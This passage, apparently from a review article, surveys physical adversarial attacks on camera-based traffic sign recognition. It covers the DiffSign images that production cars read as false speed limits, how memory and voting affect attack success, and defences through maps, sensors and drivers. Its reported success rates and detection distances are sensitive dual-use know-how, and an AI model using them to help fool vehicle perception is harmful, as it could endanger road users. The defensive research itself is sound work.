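Memory should make appearing attacks easier, and the available tests support this. Wang and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' hiding and appearing attacks, which relied on knowing the model, and found that hiding worked in about three times as many frames as appearing. Once they accounted for memory, the success rate was 87.6% for appearing and 45.1% for hiding. They also found that nesting patterns, as Zhao and colleagues had done, raised the average per-frame success of an RP2 appearing attack by 22 percentage points. With memory, nesting added less than two points because the simpler pattern already reached 98.2%.

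Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on two production cars. DiffSign uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a "children crossing" warning for the other. The researchers placed the pictures in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while a passenger in the back watched the displays. The cars showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

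After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that one success could not carry over into later runs and raise the total. Memory could still help the attack within a run, so the 97% success rate does not show that the cars misread the picture in most frames.

The difference between majority voting and spatial memorisation matters for weaker versions of the attack. In night tests with a research detector, the DiffSign stop sign worked in 47.8% of frames, slightly too few to win a majority vote across all frames. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with spatial memorisation would still accept the sign every time.

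However, one success helps the attacker only if it comes early enough. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while three older appearing attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to distance. Their detector recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres, but it recognised Zhao and colleagues' attack only from about 15 metres, which left the simulated car too little time to react.

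### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether an attacker would bother with a perturbation. An attacker could much more easily put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign is missing at every distance and angle and in any light. Neither voting nor memory helps, because the car never gets a correct reading to count or store.

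They add that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. A car that handles these cases safely is also protected against much of the harm from a hiding attack.

This argument is weaker for false signs. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them, so they expect cars to handle some false signs too. But while a car can approach every junction carefully, whether or not it sees a stop sign, it cannot ignore every unexpected speed limit, because some are real temporary limits.

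Attackers may also have reasons to avoid simple sabotage. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. For example, a projected pattern can target one car and leave no trace, whereas a fallen stop sign is obvious to every driver.

### When the driver, a map or other sensors have a say

In most of these tests, a wrong reading changed only what the car displayed. A driver who sees the real stop sign can still stop if the dashboard doesn't show it. The risk is greater when the driver relies on the display or the car acts on the reading, as the Tesla did when it stopped for the sign in the advertisement.

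Other sensors did not prevent that stop. Nassi and colleagues believe the Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. The television was a solid object in the road, so this test does not show what the car would do if its other sensors detected nothing. A projected pedestrian is better evidence, because the car slowed from 18 to 14 mph even though the image lay flat on the road and gave radar and ultrasonic sensors nothing to detect. With an altered stop sign, readings from these sensors would conflict even less with the camera's, because the sign is a real object in the right place.

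A car could use a map to detect that a stop sign is missing or that a speed limit is implausible. Wang and colleagues found that the websites and manuals of 12 of the 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition mention only the camera. These cars may still use maps, but no map would have listed the temporary signs on the parking roof, so those tests measured only the cameras.

A driver can also override a false reading, but may have little time to do so. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a highway. The car would already be slowing down by the time the driver noticed the mistake, and sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.
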